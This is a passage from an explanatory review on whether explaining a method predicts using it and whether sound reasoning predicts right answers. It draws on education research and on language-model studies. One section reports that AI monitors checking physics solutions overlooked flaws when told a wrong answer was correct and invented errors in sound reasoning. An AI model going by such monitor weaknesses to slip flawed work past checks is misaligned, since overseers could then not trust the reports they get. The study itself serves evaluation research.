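Both lessons improved the children's conceptual scores, but part of the procedure group's gain did not reflect better understanding. When the children rated other pupils' methods, the procedure group became better at telling correct methods from incorrect ones mainly because they now approved of the method they had been taught. With that method excluded, their score on this task fell by 0.26 on a scale from −2 to 2, while the concept group's rose by 0.54.

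These results favour premise 1. Children who grasped why the problems work could usually solve them, and could adapt to new ones. Skill at solving problems also influences understanding. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues review studies that followed pupils over time. In one, on equation solving in middle school, conceptual and procedural knowledge predicted later gains in each other equally well. In another, on fractions, each kind of knowledge in fourth grade predicted the other in fifth grade.

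Practice can also improve understanding if the problems are well ordered. In an experiment from the same review, primary school children solved arithmetic problems for ten minutes on nine occasions. When the order of the problems highlighted a principle, the children improved in both procedure and understanding. When the same problems came in random order, children improved modestly in procedure but not in understanding. The review cites Siegler and Stern (1998) among those who hold that children gradually derive concepts from procedures they already carry out, which would mean that some children can use a method before they can explain it.

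The two kinds of knowledge support each other over months or years, but a pupil may not have both on a given day. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues note that pupils differ in which kind is stronger. Rittle-Johnson and Alibali write that many children learn correct procedures for multiplying fractions or subtracting large numbers but never seem to understand the principles behind them.

### Explaining code and writing it

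Novice programmers provide some of the clearest evidence that explaining and doing go together. In *Relationships between reading, tracing and writing skills in introductory programming*, Lopez, Whalley and colleagues (2008) analysed the exam papers of 38 students who had just finished a first semester of Java programming. In one question, the students explained "in plain English" what three short programs did. One program added up a list of numbers, another printed a square of asterisks, and the third searched a sorted list.

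The markers gave more marks for stating a program's purpose than for describing its lines. A student who wrote that the first program sets a total to zero, goes through the list and adds each number to the total would be correct, but would earn fewer marks than one who wrote that it adds up the list. Other questions asked students to write code, for example to build a nickname from parts of several names.

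Lopez and colleagues found a correlation of 0.56 between scores for explaining code and scores for writing it. They first subtracted the part of each score that they could predict from an essay question in the same exam, so general diligence or fluency probably does not account for the whole correlation. They also looked at tracing, which means working out by hand what values a program will produce. Scores for tracing programs with loops had a correlation of 0.63 with writing scores. Together, explaining code and tracing loops accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in writing scores.

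If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.56 means that a student in the top half for explaining has a 69 per cent chance of being in the top half for writing, compared with 31 per cent for a student in the bottom half for explaining. With only 38 students, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.75.

This link is about as strong as the one in the sound experiment. If the pass marks in that experiment divide two abilities that also follow bell curves, the figures for the irregularity rule correspond to a correlation of about 0.56 too. Seiler and colleagues describe a substantial mismatch between performing and reporting, while Lopez and colleagues describe an association between explaining and writing. Both descriptions are compatible with a correlation of this size, which is useful for predictions across a class but would give wrong predictions for many individuals.

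Students in the Lopez study wrote their code on paper. Murphy, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2012), in *Ability to 'explain in plain english' linked to proficiency in computer-based programming*, found a strong correlation between students' ability to explain code and their ability to write it at a computer, where they could run it. The better programmers were also more likely to describe how the parts of an algorithm worked together.

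Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2022) reported a much larger replication in *Reevaluating the relationship between explaining, tracing, and writing skills in CS1*, using a Python course in which more than 600 students took each exam with reported figures. They also found that explaining, tracing and writing code correlate very highly, but they did not confirm the order Lopez and colleagues had proposed, in which tracing and explaining come before writing. Among 151 possible arrangements of four skills with writing at the end, a simplified version of that order ranked 112th, 9th, 18th and 125th on the course's four exams. Fowler and colleagues conclude that the skills are too closely connected for exam scores to show which depends on which.

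A grader who only wants to know whether a student can write code does not need to know whether explaining or writing code comes first. The order matters when students are coached to explain, because their explanations might improve without their code improving. Berry and Broadbent's instructed participants got better at answering questions about their task but not at performing it.

Fowler and colleagues also describe a small earlier study that found no evidence for or against a link between reading and writing code. The researchers noted that there is no reliable way to match the difficulty of reading questions with that of writing questions. Pairing a hard explaining question with an easy writing question could make students seem able to write code they cannot explain, and the opposite pairing could give the reverse impression.

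### When explaining predicts doing

People's explanations predict their performance best when they have to do part of the task to explain it. A student has to follow an unfamiliar program's loop to tell that it adds up a list, and following loops is also part of writing them. In the sound experiment, by contrast, a student could earn credit for naming regularity as the rule even if they couldn't reliably hear regularity in the next sound.

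The sugar factory falls somewhere between the two. On the questionnaire, participants predict the output of a given workforce, but to control the factory they have to find the workforce that will produce a desired output. A participant who knows the equation can solve it for the workforce, but one who relies on memories of earlier turns may not be able to work backwards from the output. Verbal knowledge seems to be more useful when it bears directly on the choice. Buchner and colleagues cite an experiment by Stanley and colleagues (1989) in which a simple rule of thumb for choosing what to do improved people's control of a system of this kind.

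How much practice a skill needs also matters. The ten-year-olds who heard the concept lesson could already add and subtract, so once they understood the equals sign they had almost everything they needed. Rittle-Johnson and Alibali warn that a lesson on a concept may lead children to a correct procedure only when the procedure is this easy. Old habits can also get in the way. Rittle-Johnson and Alibali cite a study by Resnick and Omanson (1987) in which teaching children the reasons behind written subtraction did not improve the work of those who already used a faulty procedure. In such cases an explanation is weaker evidence of skill, because a person can understand the reasons in a few minutes and still need weeks of practice to perform the steps correctly.

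Finally, it matters whether the explanation is about the problem at hand or the method in general. Before any lessons, Rittle-Johnson and Alibali compared 27 children who could solve problems like 3 + 4 + 5 = 3 + __ with 59 who could not. When asked what it means for two quantities to be equal, 93 per cent of the solvers and 92 per cent of the others gave a good answer, so this question did not help identify who could solve the problems. Defining the equals sign was a slightly better predictor. 30 per cent of solvers and 19 per cent of the others defined it correctly, a ratio of 1.6, though with so few children that difference could be chance. The children also judged whether equations made sense when the equals sign appeared in unfamiliar places, which is closer to what the problems require. 52 per cent of solvers and 19 per cent of the others succeeded, a ratio of 2.7.

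## Language models that can explain a method but not use it

In 2025, several papers reported that language models could state a concept or procedure correctly and then fail to apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) contains the most direct test of premise 1, that anyone who can explain a method can carry it out. It names the failure after Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

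The paper argues that a few exam questions can show whether a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who understands what a haiku is could say whether any poem is one, but no examiner can test them on every poem. A person who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will give that definition when asked, and will make the same mistake when writing one. A correct definition therefore rules out this misunderstanding and most others that people have.

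Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks every relevant text as valid (1) or invalid (0), and call the correct one f*. A keystone set is a minimal set of texts such that any human interpretation that agrees with f* on the set also agrees with f* on every other relevant text. A model may have misunderstandings that no person has, so it could agree with f* on the whole keystone set and still misjudge other texts. They call each text it misjudges in this case a potemkin.

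The argument shows only that an exam designed for people could fail on models. It also overstates how well people can use a rule they can explain, since nearly a third of the students who stated the irregularity rule in the sound experiment could not reliably follow it.

### Right definitions and wrong uses

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques such as slant rhyme, 9 ideas from game theory such as Pareto optimality, and 11 psychological biases such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models got 94.2 per cent of the 224 definitions right. They then had to classify examples of each concept, write new examples that met extra constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing part.

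The potemkin rate is the share of these answers that a model gets wrong, counting only concepts it defined correctly. Classification questions have two possible answers, so a model that guessed would get half wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues double the error rate for this task, so guessing scores 1 and perfect performance scores 0.

| Task | Potemkin rate | Answers actually wrong | Lowest and highest rate for one model |
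|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | about 27% | 0.47 (DeepSeek-R1), 0.66 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% | 0.23 (Claude 3.5), 0.62 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% | 0.29 (Claude 3.5), 0.52 (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) |

The models defined almost every concept correctly, so a correct definition could do little to help a grader separate good uses from bad ones. To measure how much it helps, we would also need the failure rate for concepts the models defined badly, and there were only about 13 bad definitions. But we can calculate an upper limit. Each model generated one example per concept, and after the 211 or so correct definitions, about 127 examples were right and 84 were wrong. If all 13 bad definitions had led to bad examples, correct definitions would have come before 100 per cent of the right examples and 87 per cent of the wrong ones. The likelihood ratio would then be about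 1.15, compared with 3.2 for students who stated the irregularity rule.

Asking for a definition may be too short a test of whether a model understands a concept. Few teachers would trust a student who could recite the quadratic formula but had never applied it. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore simulated a longer test, in which a model had to define a concept and also classify several examples correctly. They then checked whether it could answer ten more classification questions. The longer test improved the results only modestly.

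These modest gains fit better with models that are somewhat unreliable on most concepts than with models that classify every example of some concepts correctly and guess on the rest. In the second case, a potemkin rate of 0.55 would mean that a model had failed to grasp 55 per cent of the concepts. Five correct classifications would then raise the probability that it grasped a particular concept from 45 to 96 per cent, because a guesser gets five in a row right only once in 32 attempts. However, ten correct answers in a row is a severe standard, which a model with 90 per cent accuracy would meet only 35 per cent of the time. The benchmark also has just ten classification examples for each literary or game-theory concept, too few to set a real exam of this length.

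### Objections to the potemkin rate

*Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that doubling the error rate seems to inflate the numbers and makes the tables confusing. Doubling is a common correction for guessing, but it makes classification look like the models' worst task even though they gave the fewest wrong answers on it. The post also suggests that people have a similar, though perhaps smaller, gap. Mancoridis and colleagues did not test people on the same tasks. They rely instead on examples of errors that they think nobody who understood the concept would make.

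Some of the tasks also required more than understanding the concept. In a mixed-strategy equilibrium, players choose their moves at random with particular probabilities. A model asked to construct one had to make a player's probability equal a specified value, which takes algebra. Tasks on symmetric games could require every payoff to be a different number across both players. Taken literally, this is impossible, because players in a symmetric game swap payoffs when they swap strategies, so every number appears twice. Demands like these may partly explain why Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory.

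The models' classifications were least accurate for psychological biases, where the answer key is also the most debatable. The examples came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and the correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists. Experts can differ on whether a post shows "catastrophizing", so some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements.

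The paper also measures incoherence, which does not need an answer key. A model writes an example or a non-example of a concept, then has to classify that text in a separate query. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 scored 0.61, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. GPT-4o showed the same kind of conflict in the paper's rhyme case, which Queloz and Beckmann cite. It correctly answered afterwards that its own line did not rhyme, whereas a person with a mistaken idea of rhyme would not have noticed the error.

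Mancoridis and colleagues also automated the search for potemkins. After correctly answering a question from MMLU, a standard set of exam questions, a model had to write five related questions, answer them, and grade its own answers. It also graded versions of those answers to which it had added a subtle error. In one case, a Claude model correctly worked out that two people were third cousins and then rejected its own answer. The models' grades were wrong about 31 per cent of the time, and the paper doubles this to get a potemkin rate of 0.62.

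The paper presents this rate as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model that misunderstands a concept may also wrongly approve its own mistakes. But a model can overlook a planted error in a concept it understands, just as a proofreader can miss a typo in a familiar word. The automated rate and the incoherence score also rank the models very differently. Of the nine models, Claude 3.5 had the best automated rate and the second-worst incoherence score, so the two are very unlikely to measure the same lack of understanding.

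### Questions drawn from a model's own explanation

A few months earlier, Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro (2025) had tested whether models could answer questions about their own explanations in *Explain-Query-Test*. They took 20 concepts from each of the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For each concept, a model wrote a detailed explanation and turned it into multiple-choice questions with answers. Three paraphrases of each question brought the total to 20 per concept. The model then had to answer the questions without seeing the explanation. The five models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

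The models did worse on these questions than on the original MMLU-Pro questions, and Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro conclude that the models explain concepts better than they comprehend them. The drop was largest in subjects where the models had done best, such as biology and psychology. The researchers attribute this to a difference between surface accuracy and deeper understanding, but a weak correlation between two tests tends to produce the same pattern, because the highest scores on one test usually fall furthest on the other. The correlation here was only 0.361.

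The models' consistency raises another doubt about what their wrong answers show. A model got a consistency score of 1 if it chose the same option for all four wordings of a question, and 0.75 if it answered one wording differently. The five models averaged between 0.85 and 0.97, so they mostly repeated their wrong answers. Careless slips would have varied more between wordings. A repeated wrong answer could come from a fixed misconception, but it could also come from an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key, since the model had written both. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro acknowledge that a poor explanation, a badly constructed question or weak reasoning could each lower the score. Only weak reasoning would clearly show that a model failed to use a method it could explain.

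### Stating a procedure and carrying it out

Arithmetic gives a cleaner test because the answers are not in dispute. Zhang (2025) reports in *Comprehension Without Competence* that when Claude Sonnet 4 was asked whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, it answered that 9.11 is larger and calculated 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21. When asked how to compare decimals, the same model gave a correct procedure (align the decimal points, then compare digit by digit), illustrated it with the same two numbers, and reached the right answer.

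Zhang also gave three models multiplication problems to do without tools. In one condition, the models had to answer directly. In another, they followed correct written steps that broke each problem into smaller products and added them up.

| Correct final answers | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-digit numbers, direct answer | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |
| 5-digit numbers, written steps | 5% | 95% | 100% |
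| 10-digit numbers, direct answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10-digit numbers, written steps | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemini and Claude could also write perfect instructions for solving the 10-digit problems. When they followed such instructions, they got 95 to 100 per cent of the steps right but made a mistake in the final addition every time. When Zhang lifted the restrictions, the models passed the multiplication to an external tool without being told to, and got every answer right.

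*The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) suggests why models get long additions wrong. Models write numbers from left to right, so each digit they write can depend on carries from columns further to the right. In 147 + 253, the units add up to 10, which raises the tens from 9 to 10 and the hundreds from 3 to 4. According to the paper, models look only one digit ahead. Here they would take into account that the tens add up to 9, but miss the carry from the units and start the answer with a 3. Such errors could occur at many points in the final addition of a 10-digit multiplication.

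### Why explaining and executing might come apart

Zhang calls the gap "computational split-brain syndrome" and attributes it to training. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, whether that text explains how to multiply or gives the product of two numbers. Nothing in this process forces the model to use what it learned from the explanation when it has to produce a product. On Zhang's account, models learn to explain and to execute as separate patterns, and the wording of a prompt activates one or the other.

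To test this, Zhang wrote 250 arithmetic problems in three forms, as an instruction ("To multiply 56 and 76, first break one number into parts..."), an equation (56 × 76 = 4256) and a description of a situation (a worker makes 56 parts a day for 76 days). LLaMA2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, represented each text internally as a list of numbers. The lists for the instructions formed clusters well apart from those for the equations, and the lists for the descriptions were closer to the equations than to the instructions.

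This is weak evidence for separate mechanisms. The equations and the sentences both contain the finished answer, which could be enough to bring them together. The model was also reading 4256, not calculating it. Most importantly, Zhang did not intervene on the model. To show that explaining and executing depend on different components, an experiment would have to disrupt one ability and leave the other intact.

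Written steps raised Claude's accuracy on 5-digit multiplication problems from 10.5 to 100 per cent, which counts against a strong version of the theory, that procedural knowledge cannot guide execution. The steps helped Gemini even more and GPT-4o hardly at all, which suggests that the gap between explaining a method and using it depends on the model and on the length of the calculation.

Zhang also argues that the limits come from the models' architecture. One proof shows that a single feed-forward layer, a basic component of these models, cannot multiply numbers of unlimited size exactly. The proof is correct, but it does not rule out a model multiplying numbers of a given length or working in stages. The paper also places multiplication outside TC⁰, the class of problems that fixed-depth models of this kind can solve in one pass, but a standard result in complexity theory is that TC⁰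 includes the multiplication of two whole numbers.

A model can learn a general method of adding, at least for small numbers, contrary to a third claim that models contain only memorised patterns and no general circuitry for arithmetic. Queloz and Beckmann describe a 2026 finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama-3.1-8B, another small model, uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary sums and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month comes eight months after June, it converts the question to 8 + 6, gets 14, and then converts 14 to February.

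### Adding correctly and describing another method

Models can also do a task without being able to report how they do it. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by one method but described the schoolbook method when asked to explain. The researchers also traced the model's computation in the conversation where they asked for the explanation and found that it used the same method, so the different phrasing of the question had not made the model switch to the schoolbook one.

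Experiments that changed the model's computation support this route, unlike the clusters in LLaMA2. The component that handles "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" is also active when the model completes certain academic citations. For volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model in effect adds 36 to 1959 and predicts the year 1995. When the researchers replaced this component with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Their explanation of the mismatch resembles Zhang's: the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through whatever internal changes made its predictions more accurate.

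Other models also add in ways that aren't taught in school. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of helix. They propose that the models add by manipulating these helices, using a method they call the "Clock" algorithm.

Claude stated a rule that works, unlike the students who learned to sort sounds but could not state the rule. Its schoolbook explanation would still mislead a user about where to expect mistakes. The user would look for forgotten carries, but a method that combines an estimate with a last digit goes wrong when the estimate is too far from the correct answer. If the model had estimated 101 instead of 92, the nearest number ending in 5 would have been 105 instead of 95.

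### What longer reasoning and code change

The models in these experiments date from 2023 to mid-2025. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable and routinely reason at length and run code, so the published rates are a poor guide to the size of the gap today. The older results still contain some evidence about what reasoning and code each contribute.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which share a base model. Only R1 was trained to write a long reasoning trace before answering. Lower figures are better.

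| Measure | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Classify, literary techniques | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Classify, game theory | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Classify, psychological biases | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Generate, all concepts | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Edit, all concepts | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Incoherence | 0.13 | 0.04 |

Only the differences for game theory, editing and incoherence are more than twice their standard errors. Reasoning seems to have helped most in game theory, where a model can check a payoff table one entry at a time. Deciding whether a Reddit post shows a bias has no such procedure, and R1 did no better than V3 at that. It is unclear why R1 was worse at editing.

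Code makes the largest difference on long procedures. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Zhang cites a 2025 study by Shojaee and colleagues in which reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini failed completely beyond eight or nine disks when they had to list every move. The shortest solution takes 511 moves for nine disks and 32,767 for fifteen. In a published reply to that study, several models were highly accurate on fifteen disks when asked to write a short program that prints the moves.

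A program of this kind states the method precisely enough for a computer to carry it out. When a model can run code, being able to state a procedure is therefore close to being able to execute it, and premise 1 is much more likely to hold. The same applies to the long multiplications, where the models could state the method but made mistakes in carrying it out that a calculator would not make.

A tool cannot help a model that fails to identify which concept or procedure applies. GPT-4o mentioned version numbers when it wrongly ranked the decimal 9.11 above 9.9. In software, version 9.11 does come after version 9.9. A model that treats the numbers as versions would call a tool to compare versions, and the tool, working correctly, would return the wrong answer to the user's question.

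Longer reasoning can correct some failures of this kind. Zhang describes a puzzle in which Alice has four sisters and one brother, and the question is how many sisters the brother has. The answer is five, because Alice is also his sister. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus often got it wrong, while later reasoning models solved it. The arithmetic is trivial, but the earlier models failed to count from the brother's point of view.

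Failures of recognition are therefore the more serious threat to premise 1 for current models, but the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for slips. The evidence for recognition failures comes mostly from the potemkin classification tasks, where DeepSeek-R1 was wrong on about 9 per cent of the game-theory examples and about 41 per cent of the psychological-bias examples. Game theory has definite answers, but the figure for psychological biases depends on the judgments of three psychologists.

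## How far sound reasoning and right answers go together

Premise 2, that a sound written argument goes with a right answer, concerns the reasoning a model gives for a single answer. To test it, researchers must judge the steps and the answer separately. Studies that do this find that sound reasoning nearly always ends in a right answer, but flawed reasoning often does too.

### Physics solutions checked step by step

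In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) judged both the reasoning and the final answer in 237 physics solutions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered the same 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, in numbered steps. Physicists marked 174 of the solutions, and a pair of AI models marked all 237 by debating each one. The lead author then resolved disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

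| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No false step | 130 | 0 |
| At least one false step | 24 | 83 |

Of the 107 flawed solutions, 24 (22 per cent) had the right answer. None of the flawless solutions had a wrong one.

That zero follows partly from how errors were defined. The markers counted any false claim about the problem as an error, and a wrong final answer is such a claim. The marking rules did have a category for wrong answers with no clearly locatable error, but no solution ended up in it.

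The choice of questions also made sound reasoning and right answers more likely to go together. Yeadon and colleagues dropped questions with more than one defensible answer. One, on metal fatigue, required assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The answer key used ten million, but one million is equally standard, so a model could have reasoned soundly and still lost the mark. The team also examined 99 questions closely, judged the published answers to 16 of them incorrect or unphysical, and corrected the key for those they kept. With an uncorrected key, some sound arguments would appear to reach wrong answers.

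A grader who spotted every false step and accepted only flawless solutions would accept 84 per cent of the right answers here and none of the wrong ones. A rejection would be less conclusive than an acceptance, because 16 per cent of the right answers also contained a false step. The grader would be about 6.4 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one.

Most of the 24 flawed solutions with right answers still contained a good argument. In eight, the model later corrected the false claim or abandoned the approach it belonged to. In seven, the claim concerned a side issue. For instance, one model misdescribed the phase of a wave passing through a slab when the question asked only for its amplitude. In another seven, a mathematical error didn't affect the result. One model introduced the same mistaken factor of plus or minus one twice, so the two errors cancelled.

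Only two of the 24 lacked a valid argument for their answer. One question asked, in part, whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when a player fits a mute to the bridge. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls. Amplitude is the wrong quantity, but the answer was correct because the mute's added mass also lowers the frequency. The other question asked how many of a system's characteristic values (eigenvalues) are below 14. The model wrongly treated two of them as equal, but its count was still right because both values, about 11.79 and 11.85, are below 14.

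By this standard, only 2 of 154 right answers (1.3 per cent) lacked a valid argument. A stricter standard would also count the seven solutions whose mathematical errors happened not to matter, raising the figure to 5.8 per cent. Both figures rest on difficult judgements. The physicists and the AI pair agreed on whether a solution contained an error only 79 per cent of the time, and the lead author had to set the label for 16 of the 24. The marking also relied on the correct answers, which may have made subtle errors easier to miss in solutions with right answers.

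### Checking the argument or checking the answer

A close link between soundness and correctness helps a grader only if the grader can recognise soundness. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight AI monitors whether each solution contained a false step. Without the reference answer, the monitors averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.637. The average monitor passed 65.5 per cent of flawless solutions and 38.1 per cent of flawed ones, so a flawless solution was only about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a flawed one. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.525 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 0.844 for Claude Fable 5.

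When the monitors also received the reference answer and a note that it was correct, their balanced accuracy rose to 0.796. Most of this gain came from comparing answers. A program that ignored the reasoning and flagged every solution whose answer differed from the reference would score 0.888. The monitors' error detection rate rose by 30 percentage points for solutions with wrong answers. For flawed solutions with right answers, where the monitors had to find the error in the working, the rate changed by −8 points (95 per cent interval −20 to +3), so there was no sign of improvement.

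Yeadon and colleagues then told seven of the monitors that the wrong answers in 82 solutions were known to be correct. The monitors flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor working without an answer had identified the exact false step. When told the wrong answer was correct, the monitor passed the solution in 98 of those cases.

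When the monitors were given another model's wrong answer as the certified one, they also flagged flawless solutions more often. Their flag rate on 50 such solutions rose by 58 percentage points. In 83 per cent of the new flags, they claimed that the error was in an intermediate step rather than the conclusion.

A judge who knows the answer, or thinks it does, may therefore find flaws in reasoning that leads to a different answer and overlook them in reasoning that leads to the expected one. The same bias can distort research on premise 2. If the judges know which answers are right, sound reasoning and right answers can appear more closely linked than they are.

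### Defects in long reasoning traces

In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues at Amazon (2026) studied much longer pieces of reasoning. They had Nemotron 3 Super, an open-weight model, make 64 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2026, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers. It gave 1,536 right answers and 384 wrong ones. A jury of four other models read the reasoning traces, which averaged about 154 steps, and listed each trace's defects by severity.

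Traces that ended in right answers averaged 0.99 defects, 0.17 of them fatal, while traces that ended in wrong answers averaged 4.86, 2.31 of them fatal.

Counts of flagged traces are more useful to a grader than these averages. The jury found at least one defect of minor or greater severity in 372 of the 384 wrong-answer traces (97 per cent) and 505 of the 1,536 right-answer traces (33 per cent). The absence of such a defect was strong evidence of a right answer (likelihood ratio about 21), raising the probability from the base rate of 80 per cent to 98.8 per cent. A defect was much weaker evidence of a wrong answer (likelihood ratio about 2.9), and 58 per cent of the flagged traces had the right answer.

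Wang and colleagues caution that these defects are the jury's judgements and that nobody confirmed them. The jurors did not receive the answer key, but they may have solved some of the problems themselves and so had an answer to compare with. The figures also pool all 30 problems, so part of the link may come from differences in difficulty.

The jury's descriptions contained some useful information beyond the location of the defects. Nemotron got 71.2 per cent of the flagged problems right when it retried them given only which steps were defective, and 76.2 per cent when it was also given the jury's account of what had gone wrong and how severe the defect was.

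A reasoning trace can contain errors and still reach the right answer, because long reasoning includes many false starts. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped which steps in a trace depended on which others. In traces from three reasoning models, 79.6 per cent of erroneous steps had no connection to a final answer, 14.4 per cent led to a wrong answer and 6.0 per cent led to a right one. An error in a step that supported the answer was therefore more than twice as likely to lead to a wrong answer as to a right one. A grader who wants to use an error to predict whether the answer is correct needs to know whether the answer depends on it.

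### Problems longer than those in training

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used a program instead of human or AI judges to check every step of a model's reasoning. They trained a small model, about the size of GPT-2, on computer-generated word problems whose generator records which quantities depend on which others. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (part of the intestine) and 21 salivary glands, and the salt marsh happens to contain 21 manatees. A reasoning trace that adds the number of manatees to the ilea, instead of the number of salivary glands, still gets the right number of organs, but the program marks it invalid because it uses the wrong quantity.

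The training problems needed at most 15 operations and came only with valid traces. The researchers then tested the model on problems of that length and on longer ones.

| Operations needed | Right answers (of 4,096) | Right answers with an invalid trace | Share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

Invalid traces seem to have led to right answers at about the same rate on longer problems as on shorter ones. At 15 operations, 69 of the 4,096 solutions lacked a right answer, a valid trace or both, and 20 of those 69 (29 per cent) had the right answer. The share was 27 per cent at 20 operations and 30 per cent at 23. If few valid traces ended in wrong answers, roughly three in ten invalid traces reached the right answer at each of these lengths. The model wrote many more invalid traces on the longer problems.

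Luck explains part of this. The problems use arithmetic that wraps round at 23, and zero is a common result, so someone who always answered zero would be right about 15 per cent of the time.

For a grader with the same checking program, an invalid trace would be weaker evidence of a wrong answer on the longer problems. If every wrong answer had an invalid trace, the likelihood ratio of an invalid trace would be about 200 for problems with 15 operations and about 3 for problems with 23. But wrong answers are much more common at 23 operations, so about 70 per cent of invalid traces would accompany wrong answers at either length.

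Many of the invalid traces would have looked sound to a reader who checked the arithmetic without going back to the problem. At 23 operations, 384 of the 750 followed the expected format and had correct arithmetic, and failed only when the program compared them with the problem. Nearly all of these used the wrong quantity in some step.

How closely validity and correctness go together also depends on the reasoning traces a model learns from. Puduppully and colleagues trained other models on traces copied from unrelated problems. These models still answered 82 per cent of problems of familiar length correctly, although none of the traces they produced was valid. The researchers trained another model on traces in which they had scrambled the contents of the first tenth of the sentences. It matched the original model's accuracy at every length, but it also produced no valid traces. These models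 are tiny, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but the experiments show that a model can answer well while writing invalid reasoning.

### How often right answers have flawed reasoning

Two further studies give higher figures for flawed reasoning behind right answers. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) scored reasoning from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that 50 to 69 per cent of each model's right answers had flawed reasoning, defined as a score below 0.8. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about a supplied text, counted steps that departed from the text. Traces with at least one such step still reached the right answer 49.5 per cent of the time. In some of these cases the model relied on a fact it remembered from training, and in others it corrected itself.

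| Study | What counts as a flaw | Right answers with a flaw | Flawed solutions with a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeadon and colleagues | No valid argument for the answer | 1% | 2% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Any false step | 16% | 22% |
| Wang and colleagues | A defect found by the AI jury | 33% | 58% |
| Puduppully and colleagues, 23 operations | A failed program check | 32% | about 30% |
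| *GRACE* | A step that departs from the supplied text | not given | 49.5% |
| *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* | A score below 0.8 | 50–69% | not given |

Much of this range comes from differences in how a flaw is defined. The first two rows cover the same 237 physics solutions, but the share of right answers with a flaw is twelve times higher in the second. The last column also depends on how often the model answers correctly. Nemotron answered 80 per cent of its problems correctly, so even a fairly serious flaw would often accompany a right answer.

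### Sound form without sound content

In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) tested whether an argument can still have the form of good reasoning when its content is wrong. Akimitsu gave 38 models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each in its original form and with an added passage that looked relevant but did not affect the solution. An AI judge with the worked solution graded every response. The figures below are for prompts that asked for a complete explanation.

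| Share of responses | Original problem | With the irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answer | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Reasoning matches the worked solution | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Answer follows from the reasoning shown | 85.9% | 84.6% |
| Contains an explanation | 93.2% | 92.4% |

The passage lowered the models' accuracy by 13 points and their rate of correct reasoning by 12. Coherence, meaning that the answer follows from the reasoning shown, hardly changed. The models mostly reasoned coherently to wrong answers. Repeating the question would not have given much warning either, because the answers were about as consistent over five attempts with the passage as without it.

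These figures are averages for each version of the problems, so they do not show whether the answers and the reasoning went wrong in the same responses. The judge also had the correct answer and gave all the marks for a response together, so a wrong answer may have made the reasoning look worse.

The averages limit how well coherence can predict a right answer. With the passage present, 84.6 per cent of responses were coherent but only 49.1 per cent were right. Even if every right response was coherent, 35.5 per cent of all responses were coherent and wrong, which is 70 per cent of the wrong ones. Right responses were therefore at most 1.43 times as likely to be coherent as wrong ones. On the original problems, this likelihood ratio was at most 1.59. The averages set no such limit for correct reasoning, because all of it could have led to right answers.

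A good argument and a bad one may differ by a single fact. In a medical example from *From Small to Large* (2026), two Qwen models of different sizes answered the same exam question with equally fluent and confident explanations of the same length and form, but they differed on one anatomical fact that decided the answer. According to the study, when the models it tested were wrong, they had typically reasoned confidently from a false premise to its conclusion. A reader who does not know the anatomy could follow every inference and still have no reason to prefer either explanation.

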